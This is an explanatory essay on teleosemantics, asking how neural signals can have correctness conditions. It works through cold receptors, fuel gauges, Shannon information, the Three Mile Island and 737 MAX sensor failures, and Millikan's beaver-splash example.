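# Can neural signals be true or false? Content, function and success in brains and machines

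## What it would mean for a signal to be true or false

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and biology about how physical states come to stand for things. These states include beliefs, perceptions, animal calls and signals in the nervous system. The theories hold that a state can be about some condition in the world, and right or wrong about it, because of what natural selection, learning or a designer shaped it to do. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske published early versions in the 1980s. They were trying to solve a problem that arises with any nerve cell, which is that a complete account of how the cell works seems to leave no room for it to be wrong about anything.

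### A nerve cell in the eye

The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, contains nerve endings that respond to cold. Rivera, Campos and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Modulation of TRPM8 Channel Function by Protein Kinase C*, recorded from these endings in mice and simulated them. At 33.5 °C, a simulated ending fires about five electrical impulses a second, close to the recorded average. When the temperature drops, the rate climbs sharply. The firing feeds into the circuit that sets how fast the eye makes tears and how often it blinks.

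Physiologists can explain this firing in great detail. The cell's membrane maintains a voltage between inside and outside, about −65 millivolts at rest in *A mathematical model analyzing temperature threshold dependence in cold sensitive neurons*. An impulse is a brief swing of that voltage as sodium ions rush in and potassium ions flow out. Cold acts on the cell through TRPM8, a protein channel in the membrane that lets positive ions through when it cools. The model treats the process as a balance of currents:

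C · dV/dt = −(I_Na + I_K + I_leak + I_TRPM8)

Here V is the membrane voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the terms on the right are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels, a general leak and TRPM8. The sodium current, for example, is g_Na · m³h · (V − E_Na), which is the maximum conductance times the fraction of channels open times the gap between the present voltage and the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing.

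A physiologist can add timing to this account. In *TRPM8-Dependent Dynamic Response in a Mathematical Model of Cold Thermoreceptor*, Olivares, Salgado and colleagues (2015) describe receptors that fire rhythmically at steady temperatures, temporarily fire faster while the temperature falls, and go silent when it rises. The account can also include causes (both cold and menthol open TRPM8) and effects, such as tears.

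Nothing on this list is correct or incorrect. The gap V − E_Na comes closest to providing a standard, since it measures how far the membrane voltage is from a fixed value, +50 millivolts in this model. But the gap only determines which way sodium flows and how strongly, so a voltage of −65 millivolts is not an error.

Interfering with the cell does not change this. Rivera and colleagues activated an enzyme that reduces the number of working TRPM8 channels. When they cut the channel's conductance to 60 per cent in the simulation, the ending fired two or three impulses a second at the same temperature. The equations produce this rate in the same way they produce five impulses a second, so they give no basis for calling it too low.

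Menthol's effect on the eye is a reason to think otherwise. In *Acute Tear Secretion Response to Menthol Delivered as a Vapor*, Vieth, Griffiths and Rapson (2026) rolled menthol oil onto one cheek of 15 volunteers, so that the vapour reached the eye, and plain oil onto the cheek of 15 others. Within five minutes, 13 people in the menthol group had shed more than 5 milligrams of tears below the eye, against 2 in the placebo group. The trial was small, and at least one author has a company affiliation, but the result fits what physiologists know about TRPM8. The people in the menthol group were sitting indoors in still air, yet their eyes watered much as eyes do in the cold. The equations don't contain the terms we would need to say that their nerve endings signalled a cooling that never took place.

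### Signals, contents and errors

A *signal* is a physical state or event that one part of a system produces and another part responds to. Its *vehicle* is the physical thing that carries the content, such as a pattern of impulses or the position of a needle. Its *content* is the condition that the signal represents as holding, or that it directs the system to bring about. Its *correctness condition* is whatever must be the case for a signal with that content to be correct. If the corneal firing has the content that the surface of the eye is cooling, its correctness condition is that the surface is cooling. The same firing on a surface that stays warm is a *misrepresentation*, a signal whose content does not fit the world. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) applies this scheme to the brain, giving neural firings as an example of physical events that are correct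 if and only if the world is as they represent it to be.

Most philosophers who work on the subject think that a state that could never misrepresent does not represent at all. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, contrast representations with natural signs such as tree rings. The rings carry information about a tree's age, in the sense that their number correlates with it, but they cannot misrepresent it. If a tree grows no ring in a drought year, a forester who counts the rings will get the age wrong, but the error is in the forester's inference rather than in the rings.

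Correctness can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Vervet monkeys have a distinct alarm call for eagles, and the call is *true or false* because there either is an eagle nearby or there isn't. The pressure sensors in the walls of the large arteries, by contrast, fire continuously, as *A Practical Guide to Resonance Frequency Assessment for Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback* explains, and their rate rises and falls with blood pressure. If such a rate has content at all, it is something like a value on a scale. The rate can be off by a little or a lot, so the right word for signals of this kind is *accurate*.

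The same reflex also shows the difference between descriptive and directive signals. Sensors in the neck and chest detect the stretch of the arteries and signal to the brainstem. Nerve cells there activate others that release acetylcholine onto the heart and slow it. *Autonomic dysfunction and hemodynamic management after acute spinal cord injury* traces this pathway step by step. The sensors' signal is *descriptive* because its content is that the pressure is at a certain level. The signal to the heart is *directive* because its content is that the heart is to slow down. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the terms "indicative" and "imperative", and notes that some signals have both kinds of content at once.) If a directive signal fails, it is unfulfilled rather than false. *PIEZO Force Sensors and the Heart* reports that blood pressure fell when researchers used light, instead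 of stretch, to activate one class of these pressure sensors. If any signal was in error there, it was the one from the sensors, since the body responded as it normally does to a signal of high pressure.

Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have relied almost exclusively on descriptive examples, such as fly detectors, edge detectors and cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The complaint is fair, but the argument below concerns descriptive signals because only they can be true or false.

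### The argument

1. A physical description of a signal, as it occurs, contains no standard of correctness.
2. Design or selection can give a signal the job of guiding behaviour by corresponding to some condition in the world.
3. A signal with that job is correct when the condition holds and incorrect when it does not.
4. Selection gave many neural signals a job of this kind.
5. So many neural signals can be correct or incorrect.

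On the account in Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and they are true if those conditions hold. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call and run into trees when they hear the leopard call. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is coming, so the presence of an eagle is the truth condition of the first call. Papineau then applies the same account to states inside a single animal. Suppose a monkey's visual system produces one of three brain states, and its motor system responds to each with a different escape. These states have truth conditions for the same reason the calls do, and no one has to interpret them because the motor system's response takes the place of an interpreter.

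The conclusion follows from the premises about jobs and selection alone. Premise 1 explains why we need those premises. If voltages and currents already had a standard of correctness, we would not have to appeal to evolution.

Most of the weight rests on premise 3. Plenty of things fail at their jobs without being false. A heart that stops pumping has failed, and nobody would call it mistaken. What sets a signal apart, on this argument, is how it does its job: it helps by matching a condition, so that the behaviour it prompts suits the circumstances. When the match is missing, the failure is a failure to correspond, and that is at least very close to what people mean by "false". It also means that a signal can be incorrect while every part of the animal is in good order. In the menthol trial the channels opened as TRPM8 channels do, and presumably the endings fired as healthy endings do.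 If selection preserved such endings because their firing matched tear flow to the cooling of the eye, their firing was incorrect all the same. (Whether cooling is the right condition to put into that sentence is a separate difficulty.)

Premises 2, 3 and 4 all have opponents. Papineau names Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge as critics of the link between function and truth. They argue that evolution rewards practical success, which a false representation can also bring. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* sets out an anti-realist objection to premise 2, that attempts to explain neural content in natural terms have so far assumed the content they were meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) cites Mark Bedau among those who question whether purposes can be naturalised at all. It also cites Paul Davies's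 view that biology does not need a naturalistic notion of malfunction, which would leave premise 3 without its standard. Those who doubt that neuroscience needs representations at all reject premise 4, but *Situated Neural Representations* defends it, holding that neural signals have the sort of content that a system needs to guide behaviour and that evolution can act on.

Working scientists don't simply take the conclusion for granted either. Favela and Machery surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and a very large majority in each discipline agreed that cognition involves representations. One question described a brain area that responds to faces and then, on a single occasion, responds to a house. On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists declined to call that response erroneous or to say that the area had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less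 reluctant. Favela and Machery suspect that the scientists' concept of representation is too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs. The finding does not refute the argument, because the scenario focused on what the area responds to, while premise 3 ties error to what a signal is for. But it does mean that the conclusion needs support beyond the way scientists already talk.

### Physical facts that are not in the cell

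Premise 1 does not imply that content lies outside the physical world, because some physical facts bearing on a nerve cell are not facts about the cell at the moment it fires. Examples are the temperature of the cornea, the relation between that temperature and the firing rate, and the history of the species, including whatever advantage earlier animals gained when their nerve endings fired as their eyes cooled.

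Whether an object is a fossil depends on its history. If someone made a perfect copy of a fossil ammonite, with the same minerals in the same arrangement, no test of the two objects' present state could tell them apart. The copy still wouldn't be a fossil, because it didn't begin as an animal. Nobody thinks this makes being a fossil a non-physical property. Teleosemantics treats correctness conditions the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its proponents usually work within a physicalist framework, and they tend to accept that two creatures could be physical replicas from the skin inwards and still differ in what their mental states refer to.

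Some scientists also accept explanations that appeal to the past. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* reports a proposal by Mitchell and Potter that neuroscience should count development and past experience among the causes of what a brain does. They contrast this with a "synchronic view" limited to current neural states.

The appeal to history creates a problem. Donald Davidson imagined a creature, now called Swampman, that comes into being by chance and matches him atom for atom. It has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on the standard version of teleosemantics its brain states have no content, although it would walk and talk just as Davidson did. Hundertmark calls this the scariest threat the standard theories face. Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay respond by grounding functions in what a system is now disposed to do, or in what would now help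 it survive and reproduce. Hundertmark replies that such accounts either let content vanish whenever the body or its surroundings are in poor condition, or need a notion of standard conditions that itself depends on history. The dispute is about which physical facts set the standard. Schroeder and Nanay use present facts, but these still include more than the currents in a single cell.

### What "normative" means here

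Philosophers often describe content as "normative". When defenders of teleosemantics call a function normative, they mean only that a thing can have the function and fail to perform it. They are not giving nerve cells duties or trying to derive an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume warned against. For example, the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, which is why a doctor can say that it is malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such norms descriptive, not prescriptive, and adds that a statement of function implies nothing about what anyone ought to do without further premises. Correctness conditions are normative in the same sense, since to call a signal incorrect is to say that it has a certain content and that the world does not fit it.

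An incorrect signal need not be a bad thing. Vieth and colleagues propose menthol vapour for further study as a treatment for dry eyes. If the corneal endings have the job of signalling that the eye is cooling, the treatment would work by making them signal this falsely, and a patient with dry eyes would have good reason to want that.

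## Information, instruments and the source of a standard

A corneal nerve ending fires faster as the eye cools, so anyone who knows its firing rate can make a good guess about the temperature. Neuroscientists often say that the firing carries information about temperature. But carrying information isn't enough to make a signal true or false, as a pair of fuel gauges shows, so the argument also needs jobs and selection.

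### One bit, right or wrong

The standard measure comes from Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. For a condition X and a signal Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of condition and signal. p(x,y) is the probability that the two occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their individual probabilities. If the signal is independent of the condition, p(x,y) equals p(x) · p(y), so the logarithm and the information are both zero.

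Suppose a fuel tank is full or empty with equal probability, and the needle points to F whenever the tank is full and to E whenever it is empty. Only two combinations of tank state and needle position occur, each with probability ½. Each contributes ½ · log₂ [½ / (½ · ½)] = ½ · log₂ 2, or half a bit. The total is 1 bit, which equals the initial uncertainty about the tank.

If a mechanic swaps the wires on a second gauge, it reads E when the tank is full and F when the tank is empty. Each combination again has probability ½, so the total is again 1 bit, even though the needle is wrong every time. A third gauge has jammed at F. Since F now has probability 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is ½ / (½ · 1), which is 1, so the gauge carries no information, even though it is right whenever the tank is full.

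| Gauge | Needle when full | Needle when empty | Information | How often right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | F | E | 1 bit | Always |
| Reversed | E | F | 1 bit | Never |
| Jammed | F | F | 0 bits | Half the time |

The formula contains only probabilities. It does not compare the letter on the dial with the state of the tank, so swapping the letters leaves its value unchanged. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* to Shannon's theory, Weaver warned readers not to confuse information in this sense with meaning, because a message full of meaning and a string of nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. He took this to be what Shannon meant by calling the semantic side of communication irrelevant to the engineering side.

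Weaver added that the engineering side may still matter to the semantic side, and the jammed gauge supports this. Nobody could rely on the gauge, because a signal that doesn't vary with a condition can match that condition only by luck. *Correlational information*, a statistical dependence between a signal and some condition, therefore limits how reliably a signal can be right, but it doesn't determine what would count as being right.

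### Why an indicator cannot be false

In his 1957 article *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles, and three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full. If the child turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But if the conductor rings three times by mistake when there are empty seats, the rings still mean that the bus is full. Grice called the meaning of the spots *natural* and the meaning of the rings *non-natural*. Only non-natural meaning allows for falsehood, and Grice explained it in terms of what people intend others to believe. A nerve ending has no such intentions, so his account can't explain how its signals could be false.

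Dretske tried to start from the natural kind. He called his version *indication*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its definition as follows. A signal of type R indicates a condition C if and only if

(i) C in fact obtains, and

(ii) given R, the probability of C is 1, provided that certain background or "channel" conditions hold.

For a fuel gauge, the channel conditions would include a charged battery and an unbroken wire. Dretske's original definition also referred to background knowledge. He had to remove that reference before he could use indication to explain content, because knowledge already has content.

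Clause (i) rules out false indication. Suppose the needle points to F and the tank is empty. Because the tank isn't full, the needle doesn't indicate a full tank under this definition, so it can't be a false indicator of one. The letters on the dial play no part in the definition, so even the reversed gauge is a perfect indicator. When it points to E, the tank is full, and the probability that the tank is full, given E, is 1, so its pointing to E *indicates* a full tank.

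One might relax clause (ii), drop clause (i) and ask only for a high probability. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske's work wavers between the strict notion and a weaker one of this kind, and that both have problems. On the strict notion, a brain state that an animal learns to use must match its condition perfectly throughout learning, so errors can arise only later, when the animal meets a different environment. But real animals make mistakes while they learn, and they go on learning all their lives. The weaker notion allows for such mistakes, but a state that correlates imperfectly with flies will also correlate imperfectly with prey and with small, dark, moving specks, so the correlations alone don't determine which of these the animal is wrong about.

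### How errors disappear

Causes do no better than probabilities. On what philosophers call the crude causal theory, a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of that state. Jerry Fodor showed that this leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration is a woman called Joan, who takes a small fox for a cat:

1. Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and we suppose that its content is that a cat is present.
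2. On one occasion a small fox causes the same state. We want to say that Joan has made a mistake.
3. But it is no longer the case that cats cause every occurrence of the state. By the theory, then, its content isn't that a cat is present.
4. What causes every occurrence is a cat or a small fox, so the content must be that a cat or a small fox is present.
5. A small fox is present. So the state is correct.

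If a raccoon causes the state next week, the content will expand to include raccoons. This is called the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or". If a fuel gauge has a frayed wire, the theory implies that F means "the tank is full or the wire has shorted". A gauge that read F on an empty tank because of a short would therefore be correct, and the driver would have no grounds for having it repaired.

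A natural repair is to let only the causes that operate in favourable situations, such as good light and a clear view, determine what the state represents. Responding to a small fox at dusk would then be a real error. But the theory must define favourable situations without defining them as the ones in which the state is correct. The reversed gauge is a further difficulty because it is wrong even in the best conditions. With a new battery and clean contacts, a full tank still sends the needle to E. A theory based only on favourable situations can allow for occasional mistakes, but it implies that this gauge is right every time, because it includes no fact about how the gauge *ought* to be wired.

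### Specification, calibration and use

For instruments, people supply that fact. A *specification* states which condition each reading must match, and how closely. For example, US airworthiness rules for large aircraft require a fuel gauge to read zero in level flight when the only fuel left is the part that the engines can't use. Zero is then the correct reading even though the tank still holds fuel, and nobody could learn this by studying only the float and the wires.

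To *calibrate* an instrument is to compare it with a trusted reference and adjust it until the two agree. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018. A vane on each side of the aircraft's nose measures the *angle of attack*, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. A constant offset like this destroys no information, because anyone who knew about it could subtract it. The sensor followed the airflow closely but was wrong throughout the flight, so it is a real case similar to the reversed gauge.

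Whether a reading is correct also depends on what the instrument is used for. A sealed metal capsule that expands as air pressure falls can drive the needle of a barometer or an altimeter. Suppose a storm lowers the pressure at an airfield by 20 hectopascals. The capsule expands by the same amount in either instrument. The barometer shows the right pressure, but the altimeter of a parked aircraft shows a height roughly 550 feet too great if the pilot forgets to reset it.

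The way someone uses an instrument can also conflict with its specification. A driver who discovers the swapped wires may learn to refuel when the needle points to F. The needle is then always right by the standard of this driver's habits, although it is still always wrong by the maker's standard.

### The light at Three Mile Island

That kind of conflict contributed to the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Early on 28 March 1979, the pressure rose in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. According to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the accident, a light in the control room showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The operators concluded that the valve had shut, but it stayed open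 for 2 hours and 22 minutes while cooling water escaped, and the reactor's core suffered severe damage.

The wiring suggests that the operators misread the signal and that the signal itself was not false. The light depended on the power to the solenoid, and the solenoid had indeed lost power. On this view, the operators went wrong when they inferred from the loss of power that the valve was shut, much as the forester went wrong in an inference from the tree rings.

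But the operators had little use for the solenoid's state in itself. They needed to know whether water was escaping, because they could have stopped it by shutting a second valve on the same line. The light could help them only to the extent that it matched the relief valve's position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to base this indication on the position of the valve itself or on the flow in the discharge pipe. That requirement in effect treats the old light as a bad valve indicator rather than a good solenoid indicator that people had misunderstood.

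So the light was correct by the standard of its circuit but incorrect by the standard of its use in the control room. We can't determine from the physics of the circuit which standard to apply. The standard of use seems more important, since the light was on the panel to guide operators.

With an instrument, people can settle such a question by asking the designers or rewriting the manual. A nerve cell has no manual, and it can be described in the same two ways. When menthol is applied to the cornea, the nerve firing there is correct if its content is that TRPM8 channels are open, and incorrect if its content is that the eye is cooling.

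### A false reading with no reader

When a signal goes straight from one machine to another, no person can misread it. *Thing Knowledge* describes how chemical analysts once worked out the concentrations of elements from lines on photographic film, until light-sensitive tubes replaced the film and electronics replaced the analyst. After that change, what would have been the analyst's mistake is an error in the instrument.

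The second crash of a 737 MAX was a case of this kind. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. According to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, soon after takeoff the left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right reading never went above 15.3. The plane's MCAS software, which relied on the left sensor alone, was designed to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It did so repeatedly, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian and American investigators later disagreed about what had damaged the sensor or its signal, but nobody had to settle that to know the reading was false. The sensor's specification matched its use, because its job was to supply the angle of attack and MCAS used its output as the angle of attack.

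The aircraft's computers had no view of the air except through sensors, yet they had enough data to detect the error. Suppose that each sensor, when it is working, is accurate to within ε degrees of the true angle θ. Then the left reading L and the right reading R can't be far apart:

|L − R| ≤ |L − θ| + |θ − R| ≤ 2ε

If the readings differ by more than 2ε, at least one of them is wrong, and a computer can detect this without knowing θ. On flight 302 they differed by at least 59.2 degrees. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS from activating if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

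When two sensors disagree, you can't tell from their readings alone which is at fault. A third sensor allows a majority vote, and facts about how aircraft move can also help identify the fault, since no airliner pitches up by tens of degrees in under a second. The operators at Three Mile Island had a cross-check in the temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve. It reached 285 °F, and one of their emergency procedures listed 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open. They discounted the reading because a leak had kept that pipe hot for some time.

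However, sensors can agree and still be wrong. Two sensors calibrated on the same faulty bench will share its error, and if two of three vanes freeze at the same angle, a majority vote will reject the working one. The inequality also indicates an error only because both sensors are supposed to match the same θ, so cross-checking applies a standard that is already in place. A thermometer and a speedometer can show different numbers without either being wrong.

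Buckner gives error detection a larger role. On his theory, content depends on an animal's own ability to discover that it has misrepresented the world. When a prediction fails, the animal revises its internal states, and a state is about whatever these revisions reliably tend to make it indicate more accurately. Someone who mistakes wax fruit for an apple, bites it and is more careful afterwards is getting better at detecting apples, so the state is about apples. This would give a learner a standard that no user had assigned. But a prediction can fail only if it already has content that the world can contradict. Buckner suggests that the content he describes could build on simpler kinds from natural selection and basic associative learning. If so, error correction can refine a standard, but the earliest standards must have another source.

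### Derived and original content

The readings of a fuel gauge have *derived content*, which depends on the intentions or interpretation of users or designers, whereas *original content* doesn't depend on these. Papineau uses a regress to show that some content must be original. A sentence has its meaning because speakers associate it with a certain thought. If that thought had its meaning only because of how speakers interpreted it in further thoughts, those thoughts would need interpreting too, and so on without end.

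John Searle agrees that there is original content and holds that brains produce it, but he rejects the idea that we can explain it by describing the brain as an information processor. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, summarises his reasoning. Nothing in physics makes a physical state a symbol, so observers must read symbols into physical systems. Symbols that exist only for an observer have no causal effects of their own. A theorist who says that the brain reads its own symbols has put a small interpreter inside the head, whose understanding then needs explaining. By this reasoning, the firing in the cornea would be about temperature only for physiologists, just as the needle is about fuel only for drivers.

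Searle is right about the needle, since without designers and users the letters on the dial would be marks of paint. His starting point is also close to premise 1 of the argument, that a physical description of a signal as it occurs contains no standard of correctness. But the standard doesn't have to come from an observer. It can come from history, as it does for a fossil. The designer's contribution to a fuel gauge is also part of its history. Someone wired the needle to match the tank because that keeps drivers from running out of fuel. If natural selection can also preserve a mechanism because its output matched some condition, a standard can arise without a user.

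Searle's answer, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), was that functions are themselves relative to observers. On his view, nature contains only causes, and because we value survival, we add the idea that a heart is *for* pumping. The disagreement is therefore about whether "it is there because it did this" can be a plain historical fact and still set a standard that a particular heart or signal may fail to meet.

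Dretske (2000), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, argues that to understand what a thought is, we need a recipe for making one out of ingredients that are not already thoughts. As a boy, he tried to make fudge by melting fudge. A recipe for thought that includes an interpretation makes the same mistake, even if someone else does the interpreting, because interpreting already involves thought. So the ingredients can't include the derived content of a fuel gauge.

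Dretske thinks that an ordinary compass can supply one suitable ingredient. *Dretske's Compass* (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi) reconstructs his argument. A compass indicates magnetic north, which is also roughly where polar bears live, but it does not indicate the polar bears' habitat. If the bears moved, the needle would still point the same way. Beliefs are selective in a similar way, since someone can believe that Peter Parker is a student without believing that Spiderman is. Dretske takes this selectivity as a sign that the compass has original content.

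One question in the handout is whether anything without content shows the same selectivity. Salt seems to. It is disposed to dissolve in water but not in whatever liquid is most plentiful on the Earth's surface, even though that liquid is water. If so, either selectivity is not a sign of content, or content is so common that even salt has it.

Even if Dretske is right about the compass, it can be wrong only because makers and hikers gave it the job of showing north. When a piece of iron is held beside it, the needle swings towards the iron and, by the definition of indication, the compass stops indicating north. Dretske's remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is to define a representation as a state with the *function* of indicating something. A state can then have the function of indicating north while failing to indicate it. For this account to work without relying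 on a mind, some of these functions must come from a source that has no intentions.

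## How selection could give a signal a correctness condition

Natural selection has no intentions, yet biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood and that a heart that can't pump is defective. If the evolutionary history of hearts is enough to make these statements true, selection might also give a signal the function of matching a condition in the world.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise is as regular as the pumping, and doctors find it useful, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. The philosopher Karen Neander defended an explanation of the difference in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). On her definition, doing F is a *proper function* of a part of an organism if

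(i) parts of the same type did F in the organism's ancestors,

(ii) doing F added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is their success in passing on genes, including the copies in their relatives, and

(iii) this is why natural selection favoured the genes that build parts of that type.

The heart's pumping meets all three conditions, but its thumping meets only the first, because a silent heart that pumped equally well would have benefited its owner just as much.

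None of the conditions depends on what a particular heart can do. Some babies have a left ventricle too small to push enough blood round the body. Such a heart has never pumped adequately and, without surgery, never will. Pumping is still its function because it belongs to a type that spread by pumping, so the defect counts as a malfunction. If we instead defined a part's function as something it can do now, pumping blood round the body would not be a function of this heart, and the heart would not be failing at anything. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) also ties proper functions to history rather than present abilities.

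The definition relies on sorting parts into types, and Bence Nanay doubts that anyone can do this without knowing what the parts are for. If "heart" just means "organ with the function of pumping", explaining a heart's function by its type is circular. Hundertmark identifies this as Nanay's main reason for rejecting historical theories. But biologists also sort parts by descent, counting a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of the same limb even though they have different functions. By that test, the baby's heart is a heart because it grew through the same inherited developmental process as its parents' hearts.

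The forelimbs of the penguin's distant ancestors spread because they were good for flying, but a penguin that can't fly isn't malfunctioning. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Selection can also happen through learning, as when an animal keeps a habit because it brought a reward. Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all accept that this can create functions.

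Searle objected that functions depend on our valuing survival, but the definition doesn't mention value. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of gripping its host's gut, and someone can accept this without valuing the tapeworm's survival. Searle could reply that a hook that doesn't grip is merely different from its ancestors and hasn't failed at anything. He is right if "failure" must imply that something bad has happened, but teleosemantics doesn't depend on that implication.

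The main rival account comes from Robert Cummins. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) observed that almost all earlier philosophical work had assumed that the point of giving a part's function is to explain why the part is there, and he rejected that assumption. On his *systemic* account, we start with something complex that a system can do and break it down into the simpler things that its parts do. A part's function is what it contributes to the system's ability to do that complex thing. The heart's function is to pump blood in an analysis of how the body distributes oxygen, but it could equally be to make a thumping sound in an analysis of how doctors examine a chest.

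Physiologists routinely analyse organs this way without knowing their evolutionary history. In 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin, William Harvey established that the heart drives the circulation. But the systemic account has difficulty explaining malfunction. The baby's left ventricle contributes too little to the circulation to sustain it, so an analysis of this particular body doesn't give it that role and can't say that it fails to perform it. Some defenders of the account reply that a part is abnormal if it is statistically unusual. That works for rare defects, but if an epidemic damaged most hearts, damaged hearts would count as normal. The reply would work even less well for signals, because an alarm can be false more often than it is true.

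Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that scientists who explain how bodies and brains operate already use a notion of normal, proper function alongside a more minimal one, and that neither is the notion Cummins defined. Cummins's account and the selection account don't have to compete everywhere. A physiologist can use Cummins's method to find out what a part does and still use selection to determine what would count as the part failing. Premise 3 of the argument depends on the selection-based notion of function.

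### The beaver's splash

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Millikan often uses this example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through it in detail. Her theory assigns the splash a content in five steps.

1. *Producer and consumer.* The beaver that slaps its tail produces the signal. The beavers that hear it and dive are its consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer could be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system. In either case, selection or learning has shaped the two sides to work together.

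2. *The consumers' function.* We ask what diving did for earlier beavers that explains why beavers still dive at the sound. Presumably it got them away from predators.

3. *Normal conditions.* We ask what had to be the case for diving to help in that way. There had to be danger near the splash at about the time of the splash. Millikan calls this a *Normal* condition, with a capital N, because it helps explain how diving succeeded on the occasions that preserved the response. It need not have held on most occasions.

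4. *The mapping rule.* The signal consists of the sound together with its place l and its time t. The condition varies with these in a regular way:

(splash, l, t) → danger at l at t

5. *Content.* We apply the rule to a particular splash. If a beaver slaps its tail at this pond at this moment, the splash has the content "danger here, now".

The rule matters because a list of past signals and conditions wouldn't cover new cases, such as a splash at a pond that beavers dammed last week. Millikan notes in *A Bet With Peacocke* that many people find it surprising that something entirely new can have a function defined by evolutionary history. The rule makes this less mysterious, because selection preserved a way of responding to splashes wherever and whenever they occur.

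The honeybee's dance follows a richer rule than the splash. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of one part of the dance, the waggle run, correspond to the direction and distance of the food. If the run points 40 degrees to the right of vertical on the comb, the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun. So a dance can give the position of a newly discovered flower bed. Unlike the splash, which is either true or false, a dance can be more or less accurate, because it can be wrong by 5 degrees or by 50.

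Diving helped beavers only when there was danger and the water was deep enough to dive into, so one might object that the splash should mean "danger here, now, and the water is deep". Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that content includes only conditions specific to the signal. This excludes the water's depth, because the water is usually just as deep when no beaver splashes.

Nothing about the sound of a beaver's splash itself makes it mean danger. If beavers had instead gathered to feed when they heard a splash, and this response had spread because splashes coincided with food, the same sound would mean food. The letters on a fuel gauge have no intrinsic meaning either, but people, rather than selection, decide what a reading is for.

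### False nineteen times in twenty

Suppose a beaver slaps its tail on the water because it sees a drifting log. The splash still has the content "danger here, now", because its content depends on what happened to earlier beavers, not on what triggered this splash. There is no danger now, so the splash is false.

A false splash can still save the beavers' lives if a wolf reaches the bank a minute later, after they have dived. Diving has then performed its function, but not in the Normal way, because the escape had nothing to do with any danger at the time of the splash. This is why Millikan ties content to how a response usually helped the animals in the past, not to whatever happens to make it succeed today.

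False alarms can also be very common. Suppose that every dive costs a beaver 1 unit of energy and that diving from a real predator is worth 100. If one splash in 20 is true, then 20 dives cost 20 units and bring in 100. More generally, if p is the probability of danger given a splash, C is the cost of diving and B is its benefit when the danger is real, then diving pays whenever

p · B > C, or p > C/B

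With these numbers, selection will favour diving as long as more than one splash in 100 is true. The 19 false splashes in 20 don't alter the content, because they didn't help diving survive and only reduced its net benefit.

This also deals with the disjunction problem, in which every error becomes part of the content. Drifting logs cause splashes, perhaps more often than predators do, so on a purely causal theory the splash would mean "predator or log". On Millikan's theory it doesn't, because logs play no part in explaining why beavers that dived left more descendants. But if the share of true splashes stayed below one in 100 for long enough, selection would begin to remove the habit of diving, and on the recent-history version of proper functions the splash would eventually lose its content too.

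### Indicators, causes and tasks

Learning is Dretske's clearest case of how a state could acquire the function of indicating something. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is toxic, and gets sick. From then on, the brain state that orange and black wings produce in the jay makes it turn away. The sight of the wings triggers this behaviour, but Dretske also asks why the state makes the jay turn away rather than peck. His answer, which Buckner describes as a "structuring cause", is that learning put the state in control of the behaviour because of what it indicated, and so gave it the function of indicating that. If the state indicated a toxic insect, and a harmless butterfly with similar wings now produces it, the jay's brain has misrepresented the butterfly.

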